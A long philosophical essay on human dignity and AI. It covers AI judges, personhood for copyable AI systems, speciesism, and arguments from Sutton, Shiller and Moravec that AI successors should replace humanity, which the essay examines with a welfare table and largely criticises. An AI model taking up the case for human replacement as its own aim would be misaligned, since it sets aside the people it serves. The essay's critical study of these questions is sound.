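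Kidney allocation poses a problem for the second premise, about bearing the weight of a decision. Transplant services use points formulas to decide which patient gets a kidney, and a patient far down the list may die waiting. Nobody considers her individually and decides that she must wait. Yet most people regard the formula as fairer and more respectful than a committee that asks which patient seems most deserving. Susienka could reply that doctors still have to explain the result to the patient and care for her, and that people debated and chose the formula. That seems right, but it means that recognition can come from people around the decision rather than from whoever makes it. By the same reasoning, a court could use an AI judge and have a person sit down with the defendant afterwards.

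Susienka herself considers a related objection, that an AI which judged everyone by the same rules might treat them as equals. She answers that treating people the same is not enough, because each defendant needs someone to recognise him as an equal. People deserve, she says, "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". This is a convincing criticism of software that scores a man by his postcode and his parents' record. But she goes too far when she adds that probability tells us nothing about an individual case, since a 90 per cent chance of rain is a good reason to take an umbrella today. Human judges also rely on their experience of similar defendants, and an AI that reads a man's whole file may use more information about him in particular than a judge who has read only the summary.

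One objection to the claim that AI can't bear moral weight is that AI systems already pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. Susienka replies that this kind of agency is too thin to involve taking responsibility. She adds that even an AI that could take responsibility would lack the relationships that give people duties to one another. This second point is weaker than the rest of her case. A new judge acquires duties to defendants she has never met when she takes the job. If an AI could take responsibility, a parliament could presumably give it duties in the same way, by appointing it.

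Susienka doubts that people would often disagree with an AI's recommendations if, as a compromise, they had to sign off on them. COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was meant to be one consideration among several, but she says it has frequently become the only one. She also quotes Karen Yeung, who fears in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that human supervisors will become "moral crumple zones", blamed for systems they only partly control. The X-ray figures add to this worry, since the more accurate the AI is, the more a supervisor's corrections look like mistakes.

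Colin is a harder case for Susienka because he is human and signs every decision, but bears none of the weight. The same is true of a magistrate who gets through sixty cases before lunch without looking up. Susienka argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with the public deciding which. But a human decision isn't worth much unless the person making it has the time and inclination to think about the person it affects. If her argument is right, much of what courts and insurers did before they had AI was also wrong.

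She also thinks people damage their own dignity when they hand over grave decisions. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy fails when citizens stop feeling responsible for their society. She mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and suspects mistrust between people helps to explain it. A person who votes for this treats herself and her neighbours as having nothing useful to contribute. But handing over a decision doesn't always express such a low opinion. A doctor who refers her patient to a better surgeon hasn't degraded herself, because she has taken responsibility by choosing well.

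### Whether the word adds anything

In a 2003 British Medical Journal editorial called "Dignity is a useless concept", the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity in medicine are either vague slogans or calls to respect persons or their autonomy. When people ask for death with dignity, for example, they often want doctors to follow the patient's wishes, which they could say without mentioning dignity.

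Most of Joan's complaint can be restated in Macklin's terms. Colin didn't read her file. Nobody asked her what she wanted or told her how to appeal, and now she may fall. An official who wanted to help Joan could do more with these facts than with the word "dignity". Susienka prefers a broad conception of dignity for now because it draws attention to considerations that people might otherwise miss, though Macklin could reply that this breadth makes the word vague.

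Macklin's view has more trouble explaining the case of a man with advanced dementia whose carers put a silly hat on him and laugh. They have wronged him, even though they haven't overridden any decision of his and he doesn't notice. Macklin could say that they have failed to respect him as a person. That seems true, but she would then be keeping the idea of dignity and dropping only the word.

The burglar who gets a correct sentence from an AI judge is harder to classify. Defendants don't choose their judges, human or AI, so the AI hasn't reduced his autonomy. If he has lost anything, it must be something other than autonomy, such as recognition. Someone who thinks he has lost nothing should agree with Macklin and reject Susienka's argument.

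### Whether AI persons would make human persons matter less

So far the danger has come from how people treat one another, but it could also come from how they treat machines. Leibo and colleagues want societies to give some AI systems a tailored form of personhood, though they count dehumanisation among the problems that could arise when people treat AI as a person. One such problem is dilution, where being a person means less because more things count as persons. The argument has four premises.

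1. People give special respect to anything they count as a person.
2. How much respect they give depends partly on how they are used to treating the things they count.
3. If AI systems count as persons, many persons will be things that their owners copy, edit and delete.
4. People who are used to treating some persons in this way will respect other persons less, including human beings.

Kim and McGill's experiments give the fourth premise a little support. Machines that seemed emotionally skilled slightly lowered participants' opinion of other people. But the participants didn't grant the machines any rights, and the effect may have lasted only minutes.

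In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who aren't white. He thinks they could also extend it to posthumans without taking anything from those who already have it. By posthumans he means beings, perhaps our descendants, with abilities far beyond ours.

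Bostrom was answering critics such as Leon Kass, who feared that technologies for enhancing people would dehumanise them. He replied that a hunter-gatherer might think our medicine, books and aeroplanes already make us posthuman, yet we still deserve respect. Other critics worried that posthumans would enslave or kill ordinary people. Bostrom answered that any group might do this to another, and that societies already use laws to protect the weak from the strong. This is reassuring as long as the law can be enforced against the strongest group. He was writing mainly about enhanced people, so his argument applies to AI only by analogy.

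The analogy with extending rights to women and enslaved people is weakest on the central question of whether AI systems are subjects. Women and enslaved people were always persons, and giving them rights corrected an injustice. Sharing the vote with women gave men no reason to think less of persons, since women were obviously persons. If an AI system is not a subject, granting it personhood would be more like giving rights to a company than giving women the vote.

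Corporate rights provide some evidence for dilution. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees equal protection to every person, and its main purpose was to protect recently enslaved people. The law professor Adam Winkler reports that between 1868 and 1912 the Supreme Court decided 28 cases under the amendment about the rights of African Americans and 312 about the rights of corporations. Still, corporations didn't cause the Court's neglect of black citizens, because the judges also read the amendment narrowly in cases that had nothing to do with corporations, and they could have protected both.

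Leibo and colleagues offer two gentler precedents. Under maritime law, a court can "arrest" a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has done, which is useful when the owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person after more than a century of struggle by the local Māori people, who regard the river as an ancestor, so the law honoured them as well as the river. Neither case seems to have made people think less of human beings. But nobody mistakes a ship or a river for a human being, whereas an AI companion may sound very like a friend, so these cases don't test the premise about habits very well.

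Another difference is that AI systems can be copied. When Britain gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, each man's share of the vote shrank, but the number of women limited how far it could fall. If AI persons could vote in a town with 10,000 human voters, a company that registered 90,000 copies of its assistant would control nine votes in ten. The human residents would lose political power even if no one respected them less.

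The town could avoid this by giving AI persons some rights but not the vote. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, as when someone has the right to use land but not to sell it. They think a choice between full human rights and none is too rigid for governing AI. An AI that earns money to pay for its own servers might keep running after its owner dies and then harm someone. A court could seize its funds, as it would seize a ship, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. This AI would be a person only in the sense that a ship is, so people would have little reason to think less of human persons.

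Pope Leo has a different objection, which would apply even to such a limited status. According to Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, he told AI researchers at the Vatican that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood might hide human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". He is probably right about companies that are still in business. Seizing a ship works because the ship is worth money, but a firm could put its AI's name on every contract and leave nothing in the AI's account. His objection is weaker for an AI with no living owner, because there may be no human responsibility to hide.

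The theory behind the bundle may threaten human standing more than any AI person would. Leibo and colleagues hold that communities confer every kind of personhood, including that of human beings, and that it is not useful to ask who is really a person apart from that. But enslaved people could say that they had been persons all along and that their masters were wrong about them. If communities make people persons, it is hard to see what the masters were wrong about. The pragmatist can reply that the masters' arrangement was cruel and served most people badly, and that believing in inherent worth didn't stop many Christians from owning slaves. That is a fair point about history, but it still leaves a person like Joan relying on other people to find it useful to treat her as a person.

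### Dignity or consciousness

If communities don't make people valuable, something else must, and many people would say it is consciousness. Much of the argument about AI assumes so. The Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) describes a dispute between Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, and Anthropic. Suleyman insists that current systems are not conscious and that no evidence shows they deserve rights. Anthropic treats the question as open for its own model, Claude. But Suleyman says he would change his mind if new evidence emerged, so his position also depends on what researchers find out about consciousness.

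*Dignity vs. consciousness* (Sullivan, 2026) offers a Catholic response that puts dignity first. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, holds that human minds not only process information but also grasp truth, goodness and beauty, which she regards as objective features of reality. In an interview the previous May, *Faith groups don’t have an option to sit this one out* (2026), she called Christian teaching about human dignity "paramount". Anthropic had invited her and other Christian scholars to its headquarters, where they argued that AI, like any new technology, should be founded on human dignity.

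Starting from dignity lets people decide how an insurer should treat Joan without first settling whether a machine is conscious. Nobody knows how to settle that question, and the decision can't wait for an answer. Joan's worth would not change if a laboratory announced that its model was conscious. A patient in a deep coma also keeps their worth, and the hospital must treat them with respect even though they may have no experiences.

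It is less clear that an appeal to what minds grasp can explain why every human being has dignity. Neither a patient in a coma nor a newborn is grasping truth or beauty. A Catholic can answer that both share a human nature that includes the capacity for such understanding, even though they can't exercise it now. An article in America (2026) makes the point by appealing to the image of God, which it says every human being bears regardless of ability. It criticises Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave, for asserting equal human dignity with little argument. Someone who doesn't believe in God, or in natures of this kind, may think the Catholic account also relies on claims that need an argument.

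Sullivan's contrast between processing and grasping may also depend partly on whether machines are conscious, which is the question that putting dignity first was supposed to avoid. A camera can detect a sunset and a program can rate it out of ten, but it is doubtful that either grasps its beauty, and the most natural explanation is that neither experiences anything. *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* notes that Catholics need not accept everything in an encyclical, and that some take other views on whether an AI could have moral status.

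Human dignity can explain what people owe another person without explaining what they would owe a machine that could suffer. A trapped fox's pain is a reason to free it, even though the fox has no high rank or Kantian capacity to make moral law, and few people think it bears the image of God.

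## Whether putting humans first is a prejudice

Most people who would free a trapped fox would free a trapped child first, even if both were in the same pain. They give human interests priority. Intelligence can't justify this priority, because newborns have so little of it. Its defenders need to give another reason or explain why they don't need one.

### Equal consideration

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks there is no good reason to put humans first. His argument in *All Animals are Equal* (1974) starts with equality among human beings. He agrees with defenders of hierarchy that people differ in intelligence, kindness and strength, but he thinks equality never depended on such facts. Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, quotes him calling equality "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact".

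1. Anything that can suffer or enjoy its life has interests.
2. Racists and sexists do wrong by giving some people's interests less weight than the like interests of others.
3. This is wrong even though people differ in ability, so like interests must deserve like weight, whatever their owner can do.
4. Belonging to a species is no better a reason for discounting interests than belonging to a race or a sex.
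5. So anyone who gives an animal's pain less weight merely because the animal isn't human is prejudiced in the same way.

Singer calls this prejudice speciesism, a word he took from the psychologist Richard Ryder.

Singer's principle doesn't imply that herding cattle is as depraved as slavery, although Humanize's *Peter Singer Decries AI "Speciesism"* (2025), a hostile article on a site run by the Discovery Institute, reads it that way. On his principle, a cow's pain counts as much as the same pain in a man, but the man usually has much more to lose. An enslaved man might want to learn to read, marry and keep his children, and a cow has no interest in most of that. Singer also thinks killing a person is normally worse than killing an animal, because persons can think of themselves as having a future.

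Critics usually attack the fourth premise by naming an ability that humans have and animals lack. The *Study Guide* to Singer's *Animal Liberation* on Utilitarianism.net gives the standard reply, asking whether experiments on cognitively disabled children would then be acceptable. To get round this, the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that a being may matter more if it is a person or could have been one, which would include a woman born with severe brain damage but exclude the fox. BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, quotes the objection that a mature human foetus might then matter more than a severely impaired adult with similar mental capacities. Kagan's suggestion would be even harder to apply to computers. A spreadsheet program could have been a person if somebody had written completely different code, but then it wouldn't have been the same program.

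Singer's argument applies to anything that has interests, so it would apply to an AI that had them. Suppose a water company replaces its call-centre staff with an AI that is miserable when customers shout at it. On Singer's principle, its misery matters as much as the same misery in the woman who used to take the calls, even though the AI is made of silicon and the company owns it. If the AI feels nothing, it has no interests, and shouting at it does it no harm.

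The principle therefore determines what people would owe such a machine, but not whether one exists. It also implies that if the company ran two million miserable copies, their combined interests would outweigh those of everyone who had ever worked there, which many people will find hard to accept. Someone who thinks this absurd disagrees with Singer if she objects to the counting, but not if she just doesn't believe that the copies are miserable.

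### Nobody is keeping score

Steinbock counted the English philosopher Bernard Williams among those who supported Singer's view of equality between humans, but Williams did not support extending it to animals. In *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006, three years after his death, he argues that people who accuse humanity of speciesism have misunderstood what it is to care about human beings.

Williams begins with the Renaissance, when nearly everyone believed that humans mattered to the universe. Petrarch's followers thought humans were splendid. Luther thought they were wretched, but that their wretchedness was a central concern of God's. Bertrand Russell later emphasized how tiny and short-lived humans are in a vast, pitiless cosmos. Williams thinks Russell was still judging humanity's importance to the universe, and rating it very low, when there is no cosmic point of view from which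 to judge it. If there is no such point of view, it makes no more sense to call humans cosmically insignificant than to call them cosmically important.

Human beings can still be important from a human point of view. Williams says that people who put humans first need only mean that humans are "more important to us". Similarly, a man who keeps a photograph of his daughter on his desk isn't claiming that she is the most important child in the world.

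Singer's supporters will say that "she's one of us" is just what a racist says. Williams replies that racists rarely stop there. When pressed, they claim that black people are less intelligent, or something else that would be relevant if it were true. People who send fire engines because human beings are trapped in a burning building have no such claim to add. They could mention language and culture, but it is hard to see why having literature would justify eating pigs. If one kind of creature were simply better than the others, it might not be ours. Williams suggests insects, whose variety he thinks is as spectacular as anything in evolution.

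Williams then asks Singer why self-awareness and rationality should count when being human doesn't. If they count because people value them, then being human should count too, because people also value human beings. If they count because the universe is simply better for containing them, Singer is again assuming a cosmic point of view from which things have value. A utilitarian such as Singer can answer that suffering is what ultimately counts, and can imagine an impartial observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams replies that feeling all the pain in the world at once, even for a few seconds, would be unendurable, and he thinks anyone guided by that experience would want to destroy the planet.

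Singer and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu objected that an observer who took in all the suffering would take in the happiness as well. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by comparing the observer with Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to build a happy world on the torture of one child. But the comparison is only a reason to doubt that a human mind could bear to be the observer. Singer's argument requires only the impartiality of a judge, who can give two strangers' injuries equal weight without feeling either.

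Williams is right that giving humans priority doesn't require a cosmic ranking. But a set of College of Charleston teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice"*, points out that rejecting that priority doesn't require one either. A woman whose experience with pigs convinces her that a pig's pain matters as much as her own is also speaking from a human point of view. So even if the human standpoint is inescapable, people who share it can disagree about whether humans come first.

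Williams also distinguishes the human prejudice from racism by arguing that animals can't ask for a justification, so the only question about them is how humans should treat them. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. Williams wrote that humans live with no other creature that can answer back. Chatbots now routinely produce arguments, and if one ever means what it says, people will no longer be able to use Williams's reasoning to justify putting humans ahead of it.

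### The wise aliens

At the end of the essay, Williams imagines the arrival of aliens who are intelligent, reasonable and kind. They have run peaceful societies much more successfully than humans have, and have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture causes trouble. So they offer to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their customs. Some humans want to collaborate, while others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity".

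Williams then makes the case harder by supposing that the aliens, after long and fair-minded study, conclude that humans can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes them. Someone who thinks moral principles must be ones any rational being could share might have to agree. If she hesitated, she couldn't be sure this wasn't one more selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

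The case shows that humans can't leave the decision to someone with no standpoint, since even the collaborators have to be persuaded by reasons that make sense to them. Williams accepts that they could share these reasons with the aliens. A human could therefore conclude from within the human standpoint that the aliens are right, much as a juror can convict her own countryman.

The case shows that loyalty to one's species is an intelligible ethical idea, but it settles less about whether humans should come first. Williams thinks people use this idea whenever they help someone because that person is human. But people are loyal to many things, and he mentions the lies and violence that often come with group loyalty. Someone might fight the aliens for humanity's sake and still doubt that this loyalty justifies keeping pigs in crates. Grau likewise claims only that being human can matter morally,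 and doesn't try to decide when or how much.

People could also resist the aliens without believing in human priority. A woman can refuse to let them edit her personality on the principle that nobody may do this to a person who says no, which protects aliens as much as humans. The case is therefore hardest for people who think that only good outcomes matter, and Williams has not shown that everyone who rejects priority has to join the collaborators.

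In the reply that Grau quotes, Singer finds it highly implausible that a fair and far-sighted judge could see no alternative to removing humanity. But he accepts that if removal really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, people should ignore their tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right". His reply is consistent and unusually brave, but it assumes that people can settle what is right before they consider loyalty, which Williams denied. A mother called to testify against her son, for example, might think that being his mother is part of what she has to weigh in deciding what is right.

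Savulescu challenged the idea of species itself. Biologists define a species by facts such as who can breed with whom, and he saw no reason why such facts should matter morally. He imagined people discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. They probably wouldn't mind much, and he concluded that they had never cared about species. Grau drew a different lesson from the example. The silicon people would already have shared in ordinary social life for years, so everyone would go on counting them as human in the everyday sense, whatever biologists said.

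This is a good defence of Williams. But if being "human" in the moral sense depends on sharing a way of life, some future machines might qualify, and loyalty to humanity would then be a reason to include them.

Savulescu said that people could justify resisting the aliens by self-interest, even if morality was against it. Grau's objection that this abandons the moral question seems right. Savulescu also wrote that people might have reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line".

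### Breaking a tie

Savulescu later helped develop a more modest kind of priority in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016), which starts from the observation that morality seems to allow some favouritism. If two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other, you may save your brother, but you may not save someone ahead of the two strangers because he is the same race as you. Favouritism is therefore justified only if it is based on a relationship that has value.

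Pugh and colleagues return to Williams's fire to test whether being human is such a relationship. They first imagine a permanently unconscious human in one room and a kindly extraterrestrial with all the mental abilities of a person in another. They think the rescuer must save the extraterrestrial, which suggests that the people who sent the fire engines assumed the humans inside were persons. When each room contains a person but only one of them is human, Pugh and colleagues think it plausible that the rescuer is permitted to save the human.

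Pugh and colleagues' tentative explanation for putting humans first is that humans share a history. Together, and with nobody else, they developed the abilities that make them persons. This would justify only a weak priority, enough to break a tie, and Pugh and colleagues admit that even this may be a form of speciesism. The explanation also makes priority a matter of degree. An AI trained on centuries of human writing has some connection with human history, although it learned about that history from records rather than living through it.

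A tie-breaker of this kind is a much weaker preference for humans than most people show in practice, and weaker than the phrase "human-centred" suggests in European AI policy. A farmer might install an AI to manage a shed of 30,000 chickens. It detects disease early, which lets him pack the birds closer together. It is safe for him and for the people who eat the chickens, and it invades nobody's privacy. A regulator who asked only about human well-being and human rights would find little to object to, because the chickens' condition would count only if it affected people.

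Battaglia thinks European AI ethics overlooks this sort of thing. Even when it deals with AI's effects on the environment, it tends to reaffirm anthropocentrism, which she defines as the view that only human interests matter in themselves, and which environmental philosophers criticise. Kant, an early example, thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it makes people worse, not because it wrongs the animals. Battaglia cites the objection that mistreating animals might not change how a person feels about anyone else, in which case Kant's reason would fail.

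The criticism is fair when applied to the phrase "human-centric", but less fair when applied to European law as a whole. The AI Act's first article mentions environmental protection, and the EU's treaties describe animals as sentient beings whose welfare governments must consider. Some posthumanist writers would drop the idea of "the human" altogether, but Battaglia wants to keep part of it. She draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory holds people responsible because they can guide their actions by reasons. On this view, being human brings burdens instead of privileges, so the human standpoint remains but most of human priority is given up. The farmer has to answer for the shed because he is the one who can understand what is wrong with it.

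### Making way for something better

If similar interests deserve equal weight, and machines could one day have better lives than ours, someone might conclude that humans should make way for them. Elon Musk has said that Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a speciesist for worrying about such an outcome. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, written by a critic, names Page among those who would welcome replacement by intelligent machines.

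The idea is older than current AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Much of the argument depends on the word "progeny", which compares AI to children. Parents don't usually mind that their children will outlive them, and many hope their children will do better than they did. But parents don't normally have to die out for their children to flourish, and they know that their children can feel.

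In a September 2025 podcast interview, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward, argued that succession by AI or by technologically augmented humans was inevitable. He reasoned that nobody is in charge of humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain the most resources and power. He added that people could choose whether to regard the successors as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

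Even if all four claims are true, they show only that succession will happen, and something inevitable can still be bad. The last claim is also doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. An interview that the investor Peter Thiel gave the same year is sometimes cited alongside Sutton's. According to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Thiel hesitated when the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the human race should endure. But he went on to talk about people uploading their minds to computers, so he seems to have wanted people to change into something else rather than be replaced.

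The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humans should engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures. Shiller holds that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. He thinks people may soon be able to make artificial creatures with whatever bodies and minds they choose, and that these creatures could have better lives than humans do.

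The loss could be small only if nobody had to be killed, for instance if people stopped having children. In an invented example, a human future contains 10 billion people in each century, with lives worth 60 points each, or 600 billion points in total. If successors replaced humans this way, there would be 100 billion of them because they need less food and space, and their lives would be worth 90 points each, or 9,000 billion in total. The table shows how these totals change under different assumptions.

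| Assumption | Human future (billions of points per century) | Successor future (billions of points per century) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion successors with excellent lives | 600 | 9,000 |
| Only 10 billion successors | 600 | 900 |
| 100 billion successors, with a 1 in 10 chance that they feel anything | 600 | 900 |
| The same, but if they feel anything there is a 4 in 10 chance that their lives are as bad as they might have been good | 600 | 180 |
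| Only 10 billion successors, with a 1 in 10 chance that they feel anything | 600 | 90 |

Most of the successors' advantage comes from their number. Their lives are only 1.5 times as good as human lives, but there are ten times as many of them. Even if they probably feel nothing, replacement gives the higher expected total as long as the chance that they do feel is better than 1 in 15. For someone who cared about the average life instead of the total, that chance would have to be better than 2 in 3. The possibility of misery matters more than it first appears, since a very large population also multiplies suffering.

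To reverse the result in the first row by giving human welfare extra weight, someone who believes in human priority would have to count it more than fifteen times as heavily as the successors' welfare, which is far more than a tie-breaker.

The comparison in the table also depends on the assumption that creating a happy being is as good as making an existing one happier by the same amount. Many people doubt this. If nobody built the hundred billion successors, none of them would exist to be disappointed. Similarly, a couple who decide against having a third child haven't wronged that child. If possible beings have no claim on anyone, Shiller's future loses nearly all of its advantage, even without any favouritism towards humans.

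### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism about valuable things. Pugh and colleagues illustrate it with a case in which builders could put up a grander pyramid on the site of the Great Pyramid, but only by destroying the old one. Cohen thought people could have reason to keep the existing pyramid even though the new one would be better, because they value that pyramid itself and not just the beauty or grandeur it supplies. He called valuing a thing in this way "particular valuing".

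In personal valuing, a thing matters because of its connection with the person who values it. Pugh and colleagues give the example of a family that keeps a worn-out dining table because of the conversations they have had around it. Cohen thought both kinds of valuing applied to human beings. They are valuable creatures, which is one reason to preserve them, and another is "that they are us". He said he wouldn't want to eliminate all their bad features, since some are part of what people cherish.

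Pugh and colleagues don't find Cohen's argument a strong objection to enhancing humans. They think someone who takes a drug to live longer is improving human life, and they see no reason to call that replacing it. But Shiller does propose replacement, so the argument has more force against his proposal. Cohen's first reason also isn't a prejudice in favour of humans, because it would equally protect a species of eagle from people who had designed a better eagle. If the successors already existed, it would protect them from whatever somebody wanted to put in their place. On the table's way of counting, the successors would also have to make way as soon as something better could be built, and so would whatever replaced them.

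Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the loss, and a defender of replacement will say that 8,400 billion points a century is large enough. But preserving humanity doesn't require giving it all the planet's resources. If humans kept a tenth and successors had the rest, the total would be 60 + 8,100 = 8,160 billion points, about 9 per cent below full replacement. That is a fairly small loss for preserving humanity. Pugh and colleagues also raise the worry that Cohen's view is only a bias towards whatever happens to exist. It may be, though people who feel no attachment to existing things for their own sake are unusual.

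Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people value now depends on their confidence that others will live after them. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many people would lose heart, even though their own lives would be no shorter. It would seem pointless to start research on a cancer that might take fifty years to cure, and perhaps to write a history book or join a campaign.

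If this is right, the harm to ourselves that Shiller describes may not be so small. A last human generation would have to live with empty schools and unfinished work. Suppose this lowered the value of each life from 60 points to 20. For 10 billion people, that is a one-time loss of 400 billion points, against a gain of 8,400 billion in every century afterwards. Scheffler's point therefore hardly affects the totals. But he was mainly describing how valuing works, and a table that counts the despair of everyone alive as a modest transitional loss may be measuring the wrong thing.

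Successors might also rescue some projects. A mathematician might be content if machines finished her proof and enjoyed it, and a historian might be glad to have any readers at all. The cancer researcher would have less reason to carry on, because no humans would be left to get cancer. A grandmother writing down her family's recipes probably wants someone to eat the food, which machines would not do.

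Replacing humans with machines would be much worse if the machines felt nothing. Nick Bostrom compared a world of advanced technology with nobody there to enjoy it to a Disneyland without children. He defines existential risk in terms of intelligent life that originated on Earth and its potential for a good future. By that definition, replacement by flourishing machines needn't count as a catastrophe, but replacement by machines that feel nothing would. The two worlds could look the same from outside, because the machines in either might say they were happy.

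That possibility makes the third row of the table a weaker case for replacement than it looks. Replacement has the higher expected total there, on a 1 in 10 chance of experience, but the comparison leaves out the option of waiting. If the future lasts a million years, waiting a century to learn more about machine experience would reduce what the successors could ever enjoy by less than a hundredth of one per cent. If people went ahead and the machines turned out to have no experience, nobody would be left who could discover the mistake.

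## Whether to keep the line between human subject and machine object

That mistake is possible only if a subject, who experiences things, differs from an object that merely behaves like one. Most people draw the line between humans and machines. Some philosophers would draw it elsewhere, and others think the human subject is a fairly recent idea that people could do without. If they are right, people who fear for human subjectivity may only be attached to an old way of thinking.

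### Foucault's face in the sand

In *The Order of Things* (1966), the French philosopher Michel Foucault called man "an invention of recent date", and perhaps one nearing its end. He imagined man vanishing like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea.

Foucault's claim that "man" did not exist before about 1800 is about how scholars organise knowledge. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, he argued, they understood things by arranging them in tables. A botanist sorted plants by their visible parts, and his table had no place for the botanist himself. Around 1800, scholars began to look for hidden processes instead. Biologists asked how organisms keep themselves alive, economists traced wealth back to labour, and linguists worked out how languages change. Human beings live, work and speak, so they became one of the things to explain. Meanwhile, Kant had argued that the human mind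 supplies the conditions for knowing anything. Foucault's "man" is therefore both the knower and one of the things known. A psychologist who studies why people misremember, for example, has to trust her own memory while she does it.

Descartes's thinking subject came earlier, but it doesn't refute Foucault, because it was not yet an object of study for psychology or economics.

Foucault may be right that the concept of "man" is recent, but a recent concept can still describe something real. Nobody had the concept of a vitamin before the twentieth century, yet sailors had been dying for lack of vitamin C for hundreds of years. Other concepts help to create what they describe. There were no weekends until people agreed to stop work on the same days, but weekends are real. Still other concepts refer to nothing, such as phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things gave off. We can't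 tell which kind of concept "man" is just from the fact that it has a history.

The parts of human subjectivity probably differ in how much they depend on ideas and institutions. Experience does not depend on theories of man, since people had toothache in 1500 whatever scholars thought. Legal standing needs courts and customs to maintain it. Foucault's history matters most for self-understanding. A man who has learned to think of himself as a case for psychologists may notice things about himself that his great-grandfather never looked for, and may miss others.

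Foucault was more tentative about his forecast than about his history. He thought new work on language, the unconscious and other cultures was starting to explain people without putting a knowing subject at the centre. Sixty years later, that work has not displaced psychology, which universities still teach.

### The posthumanist case

Posthumanists reject the human being as the centre or measure of thought and value. Many accept something like Foucault's history of the concept of the human and also claim that the concept does harm, which needs separate evidence.

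The philosopher Rosi Braidotti makes this case in *The Posthuman* (2013). She uses Leonardo's Vitruvian Man, a muscular man drawn inside a circle and a square, as an emblem of humanism. She argues that Europeans treated a figure like this as the model of humanity, so women, colonised peoples and disabled people counted as lesser versions of it. She remarks that not everyone can say with certainty that they have always been human.

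A humanist can answer that these people suffered because others applied the concept too narrowly. In 1787, British abolitionists began to circulate a picture of an enslaved man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The question worked because readers already believed that they owed something to anyone who was a man, which is good evidence that the concept can free people as well as exclude them. But Braidotti's complaint is partly that excluded people have to ask those who take their own humanity for granted to recognise theirs, as the man in the picture does on his knees.

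She keeps the idea of a subject, but wants to replace the self-contained individual with a subject who exists through relations with other people, animals and machines, and who is answerable for how they act in those relations. Someone could accept this and still think that a chatbot is not a subject.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles is more suspicious of machines. *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) opens with her horror at a scene in Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, in which a robot surgeon strips away a man's brain layer by layer while copying it into a computer. She traces the belief that the man could survive this to scientists after the Second World War, who began to treat information as something that could pass from one body to another unchanged. Hayles gladly gives up the old picture of a person as an independent owner of himself, which she thinks suited only people with enough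 money and leisure to feel independent. But she thinks people who hope to upload their minds have kept the worst part of that picture, the idea that the body is a container for the mind.

In *Unthought* (2017), N. Katherine Hayles counts as cognition any process that interprets information in a context that gives it meaning. By this definition, plants and computers are cognisers, but an avalanche isn't. The definition is useful for describing an airport, where people and computers each do part of the interpreting, but less useful for deciding who matters. If a plane crashes, the passengers have been wronged and the landing system hasn't, even though the system can interpret the fog.

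### A rupture in philosophy

In a 2025 interview in the magazine Noema, the philosopher Tobias Rees describes AI as a rupture in philosophy because it breaks the modern division between humans, who have minds, and machines, which don't. He thinks AI has brought about the break that posthumanists only argued for. AI systems learn and do things that people thought only a mind could do, so they fit neither side, and Rees thinks people need new concepts for them.

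AI does fit the old idea of a machine badly. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah said at the Vatican that engineers understand an aeroplane because they designed every part of it, whereas AI models "are grown" and remain in important ways mysterious to the people who train them (*Address by Christopher Olah*, 2026). But this difference doesn't show that AI is like a person, because farmers also grow wheat without designing every part of it, and wheat isn't a subject.

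A hard case can also leave a division intact. When zoologists learned that the platypus lays eggs and feeds its young on milk, they kept the class of mammals but stopped assuming that all mammals bear live young. Philosophers could similarly stop defining subjects by skills such as conversation and keep the distinction between things that have experiences and things that don't.

*After Alignment*, a lecture from the research programme Antikythera, is about what people should want from AI. "Alignment" usually means getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions. The lecturer objects to what he calls Reflectionism, the belief that AI does or should mirror human beings. He thinks this belief has led critics into a contradiction, because those who work on AI ethics complain that AI is just like us, repeating our prejudices, while those who work on alignment complain that it is dangerously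 unlike us.

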